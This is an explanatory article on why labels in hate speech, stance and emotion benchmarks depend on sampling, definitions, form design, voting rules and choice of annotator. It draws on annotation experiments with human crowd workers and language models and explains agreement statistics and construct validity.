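# Why benchmarks for hate speech, stance and emotion can look clean and measure something else

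## How a social judgment becomes a benchmark label

In natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, a benchmark is a fixed set of texts with an answer attached to each. Researchers run a model on the texts and report how often its answers match the attached ones. Some benchmarks deal with social judgments: whether a text attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a religion or an ethnicity (hate speech), whether the writer is for or against some person or policy (stance), or what feeling the text expresses (emotion). Companies use models that make these judgments to moderate platforms, and social scientists use them to measure, for example, how much hatred a propaganda campaign put out.

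Nobody can look up whether a text is hateful, what stance it takes or which emotion it expresses, so benchmark builders ask people to judge. A person or language model that assigns labels to texts is called an annotator, and the single answer that the builders finally treat as correct is the gold label. Getting from an annotator's reaction to the gold label involves many choices, most of which don't appear in the finished file, where each text just has a label next to it.

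### One post, from collection to score

Suppose someone posts, "Another boatload this morning. Lovely. Somebody put the kettle on." One reader will see contempt for refugees, another a dig at the government, and a third mockery of people who panic about boats. The post contains no slur and names no group. Suppose also that 40% of the public would call it hateful.

The post first has to get into the dataset. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets of hateful, abusive or offensive text and found that the builders of 73 had used keyword searches to choose their material. A search for slurs would miss the kettle post, though a search for "boat" might find it. Other builders collected comments on particular pages (26 datasets) or posts by particular users (25). These methods find more hateful text than a random sample would, but they determine the prevalence,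 meaning the share of texts that receive a given label. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) pooled sixteen datasets. The hateful share of the training texts was 59% in one and 13% in another, and neither figure is an estimate of how common hate speech is online.

The next step is to define hate speech. Wang and colleagues found that 71 of the 135 datasets used a borrowed definition, 41 used one their builders had written, and 23 had no reported definition. Only 36% of the reported definitions refer to intent. Annotators using one of these must guess what the person who wrote the kettle post meant, while those using a definition based on the target must decide whether a boatload is a group.

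*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017) tested whether showing people a definition of hate speech changes their answers, with mixed results. In this early experiment on tweets about the European refugee crisis, 25 participants saw Twitter's definition and 31 did not. The first group called 32.6% of the tweets hate speech and the second 40.3%, a gap that could easily be chance with so few people. Support for banning the tweets differed more clearly, at 32.6% with the definition and 17.6% without it.

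Dataset designers next choose the answer options. Among the surveyed datasets, 34 use a yes-or-no label, 24 use one choice from a longer list, and 54 use a hierarchy of questions, which starts with a yes-or-no question in 43 cases. The layout of the questions on the screen can also change the answers. Given the options "hate", "offensive" and "normal", many annotators would label the kettle post "offensive", but that label may later be changed. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* merged "offensive" into "hate" in three datasets that had kept the two apart, which it acknowledges is a simplification. A post that annotators had deliberately chosen not to call hate speech would then be labeled hate speech.

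Dataset builders must also choose the annotators. *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (2024) describes a dataset of 100,000 tweets, each labelled by five people picked at random from a panel of 20. If the panel shared the work evenly, each member made about 25,000 judgments. Any outlook the 20 have in common affects labels throughout the dataset. The builders also decide whether annotators must follow a written rule (prescriptive annotation) or give their own opinion (descriptive annotation).

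Aggregation is the rule that turns several answers into one label, and the usual rule is a majority vote. Suppose the builders draw three annotators at random from the public, 40% of whom find the kettle post hateful. There are four possible outcomes:

| Votes for "hateful" | How often | Gold label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 6.4% | hateful |
| 2 of 3 | 28.8% | hateful |
| 1 of 3 | 43.2% | not hateful |
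| 0 of 3 | 21.6% | not hateful |

So the post's gold label is "hateful" 35% of the time, and all three annotators agree only 28% of the time. Every row of the published dataset looks equally certain. Two teams that followed this procedure independently would publish opposite labels for the post 46% of the time.

Hiring more annotators makes the label more stable, but it doesn't preserve the minority view. With 101 annotators, the majority label is "hateful" about 2% of the time, so the label almost never reflects the view of the 40% of people who consider the post hateful.

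Some builders then remove disputed items. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), the computational linguist Barbara Plank describes filtering and aggregation as the two standard ways to remove disagreement, and she cites evidence that training only on high-agreement texts can make a model worse. A rule requiring unanimity would remove the kettle post 72% of the time. Otherwise it stays because three people happened to agree, about three times in four on "not hateful". The filtered benchmark therefore contains the easy posts and some hard ones on which people agreed by chance.

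The last step is scoring. A model that labels the kettle post "not hateful" with 60% confidence has matched the public's reaction about as closely as possible, yet the benchmark marks it entirely right or entirely wrong depending on which three annotators the builders drew. Plank found that most papers proposing ways to learn from disagreement still scored their models against the single gold label. The alternative is to score against a soft label, which keeps the share of annotators who chose each answer.

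### What the label should measure

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did, because personality traits can't be observed directly either, and their terms also apply to benchmarks. A construct is the phenomenon a benchmark is named after, such as hatefulness. The operationalization is the procedure used to measure it, including the choice of texts, question, annotators and voting rule. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting measurements capture the construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) traces the term to a 1955 paper on psychological tests by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl.

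Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add a step between construct and operationalization. In this step, which they call systematization, researchers narrow a broad idea to an explicit definition tied to things they can observe. To measure text that demeans social groups, for instance, a researcher might pick the groups, list patterns such as comparing people to animals or diseases, and count how often each pattern occurs. Before anyone pays for labels, members of those groups can then object that the list leaves out slurs. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers often skip this step and go straight from the broad idea to the annotation form.

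The step matters because, when people argue over a benchmark, some may be disputing what the task is and others how to measure it. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Daumé III and colleagues, 2023) separates these disputes. It reports a survey in which 46 practitioners rated, from 1 to 6, how clearly and consistently the field defines each of eight language tasks. Ratings for sentiment analysis, a close relative of emotion recognition, ran from 2 to 6. The sample is small and mostly academic, but these specialists disagreed about whether one of their standard tasks has a clear definition. Subramonian and colleagues point out that the task assumes that "sentiment" has a settled meaning, that a reader can get it from the text alone, and that most readers will get the same thing.

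*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) stresses that construct validity is a matter of degree. There are several kinds of evidence for it.

Content validity is the extent to which an operationalization covers all the relevant parts of a construct and nothing else. In interviews for *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021), seven researchers who had either experienced or studied hate speech described what makes speech hateful. Their answers fell into eight categories, including the speaker, target, context, intention, impact and content. An annotator who sees only the words of the kettle post can tell little about most of these. For example, if the author works for a refugee charity, the post is probably a joke at someone else's expense.

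A measure has convergent validity when it agrees with other measures of the same construct. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025) tests this on 1,000 messages from the social network Parler, half of which contained a term from a hate speech word list. The language model GPT-4o rated the messages with listed terms as more hateful on average (2.39 against 1.48, a difference of about 0.84 standard deviations). This supports the word list, though perhaps only weakly. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a measure that hasn't been properly validated gives a false sense of security, and GPT-4o may be reacting to the same words.

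Models trained on one hate speech dataset do much worse on others, according to the research that *xList-Hate* (2026) reviews. This is partly because the datasets define hate speech differently, but uneven sampling and models that learn shortcuts also contribute. A drop in score therefore does not prove on its own that two datasets measure different constructs.

Discriminant validity requires that a measurement not pick up a neighbouring construct. Studies of hate speech have often used scores from Google's Perspective API, which rates the toxicity of comments. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) objects that toxicity covers rude or unreasonable language in general, while hate speech targets people for protected characteristics. A furious comment about parking is toxic but not hateful, and the kettle post may be hateful even though it is polite. Topic, dialect and writing style can also affect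 a measurement, and *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls for researchers to name such influences in advance and test for them.

Testing criterion validity means comparing the labels with evidence from outside the labelling exercise. If the labels capture hatefulness, they ought to help predict its effects, such as reports from the people targeted or their departure from the platform. Some disciplines treat criterion validity as part of construct validity, and others keep it separate. Jacobs and Wallach include it under the name of predictive validity, and distinguish it from what machine learning researchers usually mean by prediction. A model that correctly guesses the gold labels of unseen posts has predicted more output from the same labelling procedure, which it could do perfectly even if the procedure measured the wrong thing.

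Benchmark builders do not reliably gather evidence that their benchmarks measure what they claim to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers that introduced them, 78.2% defined the phenomenon being measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For scoring, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching against a correct answer.

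Most of these benchmarks don't concern hate speech, and the largest category was reasoning, so the review is evidence about common practice in the field and not about any one dataset. Coding the papers also required judgment. On 46 papers that two reviewers read, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. For subjective labels, Bean and colleagues recommend metrics that reflect the spread of opinion rather than a single aggregated answer.

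### What agreement statistics measure

Many builders offer a different kind of evidence, namely that their annotators agreed with one another. Raw agreement is a poor guide, because people who mostly give the same answer will agree often by accident. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here Po is the observed share of texts on which the two annotators agree, and Pe is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Suppose two annotators agree on 90% of posts, and each labels 90% of posts "not hateful". By chance, they would both choose "not hateful" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of posts and "hateful" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so Pe is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each had used the two labels equally often, Pe would be 0.50 and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.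 Kappa therefore depends on how common each label is, which depends on how the builders collected the posts.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and with missing answers, and on a rating scale it can count small disagreements less than large ones. Klaus Krippendorff devised it for the analysis of media content. He recommends a minimum of 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is tolerable, according to *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*. Those thresholds rest on the requirement that coders be interchangeable. This is reasonable when people apply a codebook, but when they give their opinion of the kettle post, it rules out the differences between them that a researcher might want to study.

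Both statistics measure reliability, which is whether the procedure gives the same result when someone repeats it. A procedure can easily be reliable without being valid, which means giving the right result. For example, annotators who are told to mark every post containing the word "boat" as hateful will reach a kappa close to 1.

In *Manufactured Divisiveness*, Ferrara (2026) ran a language-model detector over tweets from seven state-backed influence campaigns. The detector matched human labels with a kappa of 0.82 on a 100-item test set, and it flagged 5,457 items in the campaigns. Ferrara then sorted the flagged items by target. Only 50.1% attacked people for their identity, while 30.4% attacked parties, politicians or ideologies, and 19.5% attacked states and their foreign policy. In one Venezuelan campaign, 94% of the flagged material was partisan. Researchers and policy people often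 report the flagged share from such detectors as a hate rate, which here would have overstated hate roughly twofold.

The 0.82 was sound, because the human labels recorded hostility toward an out-group and the detector found it. The error would come from calling that hostility "hate". The sorting is less reliable, since its rule agreed with an expert at a kappa of only 0.52, and two experts agreed with each other at 0.44. But when Ferrara moved the boundary of identity hate as far as was plausible in each direction, the share stayed between 45% and 67%. It seems fairly safe to say there is a gap, though its size is uncertain.

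### Error, opinion and the need to decide

The habit of treating disagreement between annotators as a fault comes from tasks where it usually is one. Wajdi Zaghouani spent a decade building grammatical resources for Arabic before moving on to social media. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that disagreement in syntactic annotation usually meant that the guidelines were unclear or someone had made a mistake, and that better guidelines and more training fixed it. The same approach "worked badly for hate speech, stance detection, and emotion recognition." Arabic speakers from different countries and political camps often sincerely disagreed about whether a statement was offensive, and about why. The project had set out to study that range of opinion, but a majority vote removed it. Zaghouani thinks the resulting benchmarks look clean but measure something subtly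 different from what their makers intended. This account is based on Zaghouani's experience and gives no figures on how much of the disagreement was sincere.

Plank calls the general phenomenon human label variation, and limits the term to differences between labels that reflect plausible readings of the text. These differences may arise because the text is ambiguous, the annotator is unsure, annotators really disagree, or the question has more than one right answer. The term excludes errors caused by lapses of attention.

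A lot of disagreement between annotators may still be carelessness or misreading. *Digital Guardians* (2025) used a German test set of 1,592 texts and found some labels that were wrong under the dataset's own rules, including "not hate speech" for a comment that calls someone a pig. A difference in perspective would not justify that label. The researchers reviewed 313 labels in total. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), which covers a task in which annotators name the unstated logical link between two passages, also attributes part of the variation to misinterpretation.

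When annotators split 2–1 over whether a remark is offensive, the split could have several causes, and a single round of labels cannot separate them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four, using offensiveness as an illustration. Two people may have different but consistent thresholds, so that one always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and the other never does. A remark like "Oh, that's just perfect" may be so unclear out of context that neither would answer consistently. Some annotators regularly miss sarcasm that would offend them if they noticed it. Anyone can also click the wrong button when tired.

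Separating annotation errors from genuine disagreement requires going back to the annotators. Chew and colleagues analysed a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, for 500 pairs, and returned two months later to assess their own and each other's answers. When "error" meant departing from the consensus, error rates varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When it meant an answer that the annotator later rejected, there was almost no variation between items (0.05) and a lot between annotators (1.19). The same labels can therefore make either the texts or the annotators look like the source of error, depending on whether answers are checked against the consensus or against the annotator's own later judgment. The dataset has only four annotators and covers an inference task, so these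 numbers should not be applied to hate speech.

The other argument for a single label is practical. A moderator has to either leave the kettle post up or take it down. A majority vote is a defensible way to make that decision, but it becomes misleading when someone later reads the result as a measurement of how hateful the post is. Keeping the individual votes would let a platform choose its own cut-off, perhaps a low one for threats and a higher one for jokes, if there were enough votes, but three are too few. One "hateful" vote out of three occurs 43% of the time when 40% of the public finds a post hateful, and still 29% of the time when 60% does. A usable estimate of the share of people who find a post hateful needs many more annotators per text, which means fewer texts on a fixed budget.

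## Hate speech tweets labelled under five versions of the same form

Three experiments on how the design of a labelling task affects hate speech labels took their tweets from the same dataset, which Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues introduced in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017). They built it because they thought earlier researchers had counted too much language as hate speech when it was only offensive. They searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hateful, and collected all the tweets of the 33,458 users they found. From these they drew about 25,000 tweets containing a listed term. At least three crowd workers put each tweet into one of three categories: hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither.

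The workers read instructions that defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or is meant to insult or humiliate its members. The instructions also warned that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech.

Suppose a tweet insults a woman with an ethnic slur and then calls her a whore. It is both hateful and offensive, but the form allows only one answer. Read literally, the form requires "hate speech", because the middle category is only for offensive tweets that are not hate speech. But an annotator who is sure that the tweet is offensive, and less sure that it attacks a group, may choose the middle category. Three annotators who would all have chosen "both" if the form had offered it can then split two to one, and the dataset will record this as a disagreement about the tweet.

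CrowdFlower, the company that supplied the workers, reported 92% agreement, but in the published figures all the coders of a tweet agreed in only 66% of cases. A majority chose "hate speech" for 5% of tweets, and everyone did for 1.3%, so only about a quarter of the hate speech labels were unanimous, compared with about 70% of the "offensive" labels. The best classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained on these labels had an overall F1 score of 0.90 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). It did much worse on hate speech. It found 61% of the tweets with that label, and only 44% of the tweets it flagged as hate speech had the label.

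Some of the labels were doubtful too. Davidson and colleagues found that coders had labelled a tweet complaining about curiosity as hate speech, apparently because it contained the word "bitch", and had given the same label to one calling for a boycott of the "racist" Redskins. They suspected that the coders had skimmed the tweets. They also noticed that coders tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful but sexist ones as only offensive, although an insult to women as a group fits the definition of hate speech. They attributed this to social bias. The form may have contributed by offering a milder category for such tweets.

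### Five forms with the same definitions

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, replaced the old labels on 3,000 of the tweets with new ones. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and randomly assigned each person to one of five forms. The groups should therefore differ only in the form they used, and a check of the annotators' demographics found no meaningful imbalance. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets. Three people labelled each tweet under each form, so each tweet has fifteen labels for hate speech and fifteen for offensive language.

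All annotators began with the same tutorial, which gave definitions adapted from the original dataset. They could look up these definitions at any time. The tutorial used the Redskins tweet as an example of what is not hate speech. All five forms allowed a tweet to be both hateful and offensive, because Kern and colleagues considered the original categories "too restrictive and difficult for annotators". The percentages below are shares of individual labels, before any majority vote.

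| Form | What the annotator did | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | Ticked hate speech, offensive language, both or neither | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens, hate speech first | Answered on hate speech, then saw the same tweet again and answered on offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens, offensive first | Answered the same two questions in the opposite order | 58.5% | 28.2% |
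| Two rounds, hate speech first | Answered on hate speech for every tweet, then went through them all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Two rounds, offensive first | Went through every tweet for offensive language, then again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

So a team that asked about hate speech in a separate opening round would report a quarter more of it than a team that put everything on one screen, even with the same tweets and definition. The one-screen form produced the lowest share of both labels. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common form, since it needs the fewest clicks.

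Kern and colleagues offer two explanations for the low shares but can't separate them with their data. People may have ticked one box and moved on, even when both applied. Or seeing the two categories side by side may have made them think too hard about the difference. The hate speech button also came first, and Kern and colleagues regret not including a sixth form with the buttons reversed.

The tutorial's definition of offensive language could also explain part of the gap in that label (51.6% against 58% or 59% on most other forms), though not the gap in hate speech. The tutorial defined offensive language as highly offensive language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech", but then presented a tweet as an example of both. An annotator who followed the definition literally would tick only "hate speech" for a hateful tweet, but would probably say yes if asked on a separate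 screen whether the tweet contained offensive language.

In the two-round forms, annotators answered yes to each question more often when it came in the first round than in the second (33.5% against 31.8% for hate speech, and 59.0% against 54.4% for offensive language). Kern and colleagues suggest that annotators were tired or bored by the second round, but did not test this. This effect would always fall on the question asked second, so adding annotators would not average it out.

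### Questions that annotators could skip

*Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which several of the same researchers found larger shifts with only 20 tweets. Slides about the experiment, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), give the exact questions. All 1,007 annotators labelled the same 20 tweets from the Davidson dataset. One group chose the best of three categories in a single question. A second group was asked whether the tweet contained hate speech, and was asked about offensive language only if they answered no. A third group was asked about offensive language first, and about hate speech only if they answered yes. Each version came with and without a "don't know" option.

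Kern and colleagues report the percentages for hate speech and offensive language, and the last column here is the remainder. The offensive column must exclude tweets labelled as hate speech, because in the last version the offensive share is smaller than the hate speech share, even though annotators could choose hate speech only after calling a tweet offensive.

| Version | Hate speech | Offensive only | Remainder |
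|---|---|---|---|
| Single question | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech question first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language question first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

Kern and colleagues present this as an effect of question order, but the versions also differ in which answer gets an annotator to the next tweet sooner. When the hate speech question comes first, "no" brings up a second question and "yes" doesn't. When the offensive language question comes first, "no" is the quicker answer. Survey researchers have long known that people give false answers to avoid follow-up questions, and the results are consistent with annotators doing the same. The version where "yes, hate speech" was the quicker answer has the most tweets labelled hate speech, and the version where "not offensive" was the quicker answer has the most labelled neither hate speech nor offensive.

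Honest annotators could also produce the same pattern. The kettle post contains no rude words, so someone who reads "offensive language" as rude language would answer no and never see the question about whether the post was hateful.

In the larger experiment, everyone was asked both questions, whichever form they used. Reversing the order changed the hate speech share by 1.4 points in the two-screen forms and 1.7 in the two-round forms, compared with 7.3 points here. The tweets differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that skipping a question matters more than the order.

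The order of the tweets mattered more than either. Eckman and colleagues report that annotators labelled a group of moderately hateful tweets hate speech 51% of the time when less hateful tweets had come before them, and 33% of the time when more hateful ones had. A nasty tweet seems mild after a run of vicious ones. They call this "some evidence" in their slides, and with 20 tweets it can't be much more than that. If the effect is general, the way builders collect their texts also affects how annotators judge them. Annotators would be less likely to label a given tweet hate speech in a dataset full of slurs from a keyword search than in an ordinary sample of tweets.

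### How much of the disagreement comes from the form

Kern and colleagues also took the majority label for each tweet under each of the five forms and compared the forms in pairs. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.48 and 0.60 for hate speech and between 0.63 and 0.74 for offensive language. If the forms were interchangeable, one might expect values near 1.

But a majority of three is unstable, as the kettle post showed, so alpha would fall well short of 1 even between two identical forms. If 60% of the tweets each seemed hateful to one person in ten, 25% to half of all people, and 15% to 85% of people, 31% of labels would be "hate speech", close to what Kern and colleagues found. If two teams used the same form on these tweets and each took a majority of three, alpha between their labels would be about 0.57. These numbers are invented and could be off in either direction, but they show that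 values like 0.48 to 0.60 could arise without any effect of the form.

The differences among the hate speech values also look more like noise than an effect of layout. The two-screen forms differ only in the order of their questions, yet their labels matched each other less well (0.54) than the labels from the one-screen form matched those from the two-screen form with hate speech first (0.60). The offensive language values show a clearer sign of the form's effect. The one-screen labels matched those from the other four forms at 0.63 to 0.66, while the labels from those four matched one another at 0.70 to 0.74.

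A better test would compare how often two people agree when they used the same form and when they used different ones. If the form changes how people judge particular tweets, people who shared a form should agree more. Kern and colleagues don't report this comparison, but anyone could make it with their published data, *Tweet Annotation Sensitivity Experiment 2*, which include every individual answer.

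The differences in prevalence are much stronger evidence, because each percentage is based on about 9,000 labels. They still depend on which people were in each group of about 180. In the 20-tweet experiment, differences between annotators explained 3% of the variation in labels. If the same is true here, two groups using identical forms would typically differ by about one percentage point in their share of hate speech labels. The 6.7-point gap between the one-screen form and the two-round form with hate speech first is far too large to be explained by who was in each group. The 1.4-point gap between the two-screen forms might be due to chance, although it was statistically significant in Kern and colleagues' own test.

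They also chose tweets that people were likely to disagree about. To get a range of difficulty, they sorted the corpus by how the original coders had voted and took roughly equal numbers from most of the groups. The original coders had split on 64% of the chosen tweets, compared with about a third of the whole corpus. A majority had voted "hate speech" for 25% of the chosen tweets, compared with 5% of the corpus. Borderline tweets are presumably the ones where changing the form can change the answer, so the shift would probably be smaller in percentage points in a corpus with fewer of them. It might not be smaller relative to the amount of hate speech, since a shift of one or two points is large when only 5% of tweets are labelled hate speech to begin with.

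### Why the test scores looked normal

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate model on the labels from each form. They used BERT, an older language model that researchers often adapt to classification, with 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing. If each form had produced its own version of hate speech, a model trained on one form's labels should do best on test labels from the same form. It didn't. On a test set that combined all the forms, the five hate speech models had almost the same balanced accuracy, from 0.68 to 0.70. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on hateful and non-hateful tweets, so guessing gives 0.50.)

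Suppose one version of the form leads people to count slightly milder tweets as hate speech. A model trained on their labels learns to do the same. Because the test labels come from the same form, the model's score is about the same as it would be if the form had led people to be stricter.

Testing across forms could expose the difference, but a shift of a few points changes few labels, and the labels were already noisy. Kern and colleagues scored the models against each annotator's answer separately, so when three annotators split two to one, any answer a model gave counted as wrong at least once. With scores around 0.70, a small mismatch between forms is hard to see.

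Hate speech models scored highest when tested on labels from the one-screen form, whichever form their training labels came from. A team that switched its test set to that form might see the higher score and think it had built a better model.

The models' predictions also agreed with one another more than the labels did. For hate speech, alpha was 0.75 to 0.84 between the models' predictions, against 0.48 to 0.60 between the majority labels. This is consistent with much of the disagreement between labels being sampling variation, since a model trained on 6,750 labels averages out much of the randomness in individual labels. It isn't proof, because the models all started from the same version of BERT and may share its errors. For offensive language, the form still affected the predictions after training. The model trained on one-screen labels agreed with the others at only 0.68 to 0.75, while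 the others agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90.

### The same tweets labelled by language models

Many researchers now have language models do the labelling, which avoids annotators who get tired or click through to finish sooner. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether this also removes the effect of the form. Seven models, among them GPT-5.4, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3, labelled the same 3,000 tweets under twelve task designs, all with the same definitions. The models answered the questions about hate speech and offensive language either in one reply, in one of two orders, or in separate requests. They saw tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and gave labels alone or with a confidence score from 0 to 100%. Every combination ran three times, which produced 755,999 labels for hate speech and as many for offensive language.

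For hate speech and offensive language combined, the median kappa was 0.91 when Reiter and colleagues repeated a design with the same model, and 0.76 when they changed the design but kept the model. The median between the models and the human majority was 0.54. This lower agreement counts less against the models because the majority labels from different human forms had matched one another only at 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech and 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language.

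The estimated share of hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the 84 combinations of model and design, even though they all used the same tweets and the same definition. Much of this variation came from the choice of model. Averaged over all the designs, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%.

The effects of the designs also varied by model, so a correction worked out for one model could easily make another worse. Batching, which cuts the cost by about 76%, raised the hate speech share by 11 points for the small model Llama 3.1 8B and by 9 points for Mistral Large 3, but lowered it by 4 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

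Experiments on people don't predict these effects either. Putting both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6 points but raised the models' share by almost 3 points. Among designs without a confidence question, the hate speech share varied about 1.9 times as much for the models as it did across the human forms. The two sets of designs differed, so this ratio is only a rough guide.

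#### What a design effect of 110.6 means

Reiter and colleagues use the term "instrument uncertainty" for the variation that comes from the choice of model and task design. They show its size with the design effect, a measure from survey statistics that divides the total variance of an estimate by the variance from sampling alone.

Someone who labels 3,000 tweets and finds that about a third are hate speech would normally report a margin of error of ±1.7 percentage points, which accounts only for chance in which tweets were sampled. Adding the variation between repeated runs raises the margin to ±1.8 points. Adding the variation between task designs raises it to ±11.4, and adding the choice of model raises it to ±17.7. The final variance is 110.6 times the sampling variance. The margin grows with the square root of the variance, so it is about 10.5 times as wide, which is the margin the researcher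 would normally report after labelling only 27 tweets.

The design effect of 110.6 applies to a sample of 3,000 tweets. Labelling more tweets reduces the sampling variance but not the variance from the instrument, so the same models and designs would give a design effect of about 12 with 300 tweets and about 1,100 with 30,000. The margin of ±17.7 points is probably more useful to remember. For someone who already has a good reason to use a particular kind of model, model choice can be left out, which gives a design effect of 45.5 and a margin of ±11.4 points.

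Even these margins assume that all the setups are about equally reasonable, which is debatable. Llama 3.1 8B often gave different answers when it repeated the same task, with an average kappa of 0.46, and few careful researchers would choose it after seeing that. Seven models are also a small sample for estimating how much models differ, and none of them was a Claude or Gemini model. GPT-5.4 was the most consistent, with an average kappa of 0.84 across designs, but its hate speech label still changed with the design for 14.6% of the tweets.

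#### Why consistent labels can mislead

A kappa of 0.91 would easily pass Krippendorff's threshold, but that threshold is meant for agreement between separate people. Running one model three times is more like asking one person three times. If the model treats every slur as hate speech, it will do so in all three runs.

Llama 4 was the most repeatable of the seven models, with an average kappa of 0.97 between runs. But its agreement with itself fell to 0.56 between some pairs of designs. Its average agreement with the human majority was 0.50, below GPT-5.4's 0.59. A researcher who tried one design and checked only that the labels were stable would have picked Llama 4 as the best annotator. Agreement with people doesn't establish validity either, because the human labels also depended on the form. Reiter and colleagues state that their experiment does not address validity.

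Asking the models how confident they were did not solve the problem. Stated confidence tracked a model's agreement with itself more closely than its agreement with an individual person. It also depended on the design. Average confidence in the offensive language labels dropped by 6.6 points when tweets came in batches. Reiter and colleagues conclude that filtering out low-confidence labels can't replace a comparison of designs. That seems right for estimates of prevalence, but their figures suggest that confidence has some use. When one tweet's hate speech label changed between designs and another's didn't, GPT-5.4 was less confident about the first in about 93% of such pairs. For Llama 3.1 8B the figure was 68%, where guessing would give 50%. Low confidence from a good model can therefore help identify tweets that need a second look, but it doesn't show how much the overall percentage would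 change.

Both papers propose using more than one form. Kern and colleagues suggest varying the layout within a dataset, so that no single form determines all the labels. Reiter and colleagues want researchers to try at least two reasonable designs before reporting a percentage, and a wider range when the percentage is the main result. This would show how much the answer depends on the form, but not which form comes closest to measuring hate speech. The choice of form is less of a problem for studies that only compare groups or months under one fixed setup, provided the setup affects every group or month in the same way.

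## Hate speech labelled by written rules and by personal opinion

Benchmark builders can ask annotators to apply a written definition of hate speech whether or not they agree with it, or they can ask for annotators' own opinions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. They argue that builders should pick one and say which, because the two kinds of label have different uses.

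A platform that wants a model to apply its content policy needs prescriptive labels, which come from people who followed that policy. Facebook's moderators, for example, worked from 300 pages of guidelines, according to a 2021 leak. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, which record annotators' own opinions, like answers to a survey.

Suppose a platform's rules ban all sarcastic remarks about refugees arriving. Annotators who follow the rules will label the kettle post "hateful", although 60% of the public would disagree. The label applies the policy correctly but would be wrong as a measure of public opinion.

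### Two hundred disputed tweets and three sets of instructions

To show how much the instructions matter, Röttger and colleagues took 200 tweets from the Davidson dataset on which the original coders had split two to one. The majority had called half of these tweets hateful. The researchers recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled all 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful.

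The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and was told to ignore what other people might think. The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" It was told to set personal feelings aside and was given a link to detailed criteria. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but had only a one-sentence definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or targets people for belonging to one.

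| Group | What annotators had to go on | How often two annotators disagreed about a tweet | Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two annotators) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Their own opinion | 26.1% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Detailed criteria | 6.3% | 0.78 |
| Control | A one-sentence definition | 27.5% | 0.15 |

If every tweet had split a group in the same way, 26.1% would correspond to a vote of about 17 to 3, and the prescriptive group's 6.3% would fall between 19 to 1 and unanimity.

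The control group was given a definition and a question about criteria, yet its members disagreed with each other as much as the people who gave their personal opinions. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little guidance tend to fall back on their own views.

That makes sense, because the short definition leaves a lot open. An annotator reading a tweet that calls a woman a "bitch" still has to decide whether the word is abusive in this context, and whether the writer is attacking her for being a woman. With only the short definition, the annotator decides from a personal opinion of what is hateful. Detailed criteria settle many of these points in advance. The annotator then only has to check whether the tweet contains what the rule describes, and people with opposite views about hate speech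 can agree on that.

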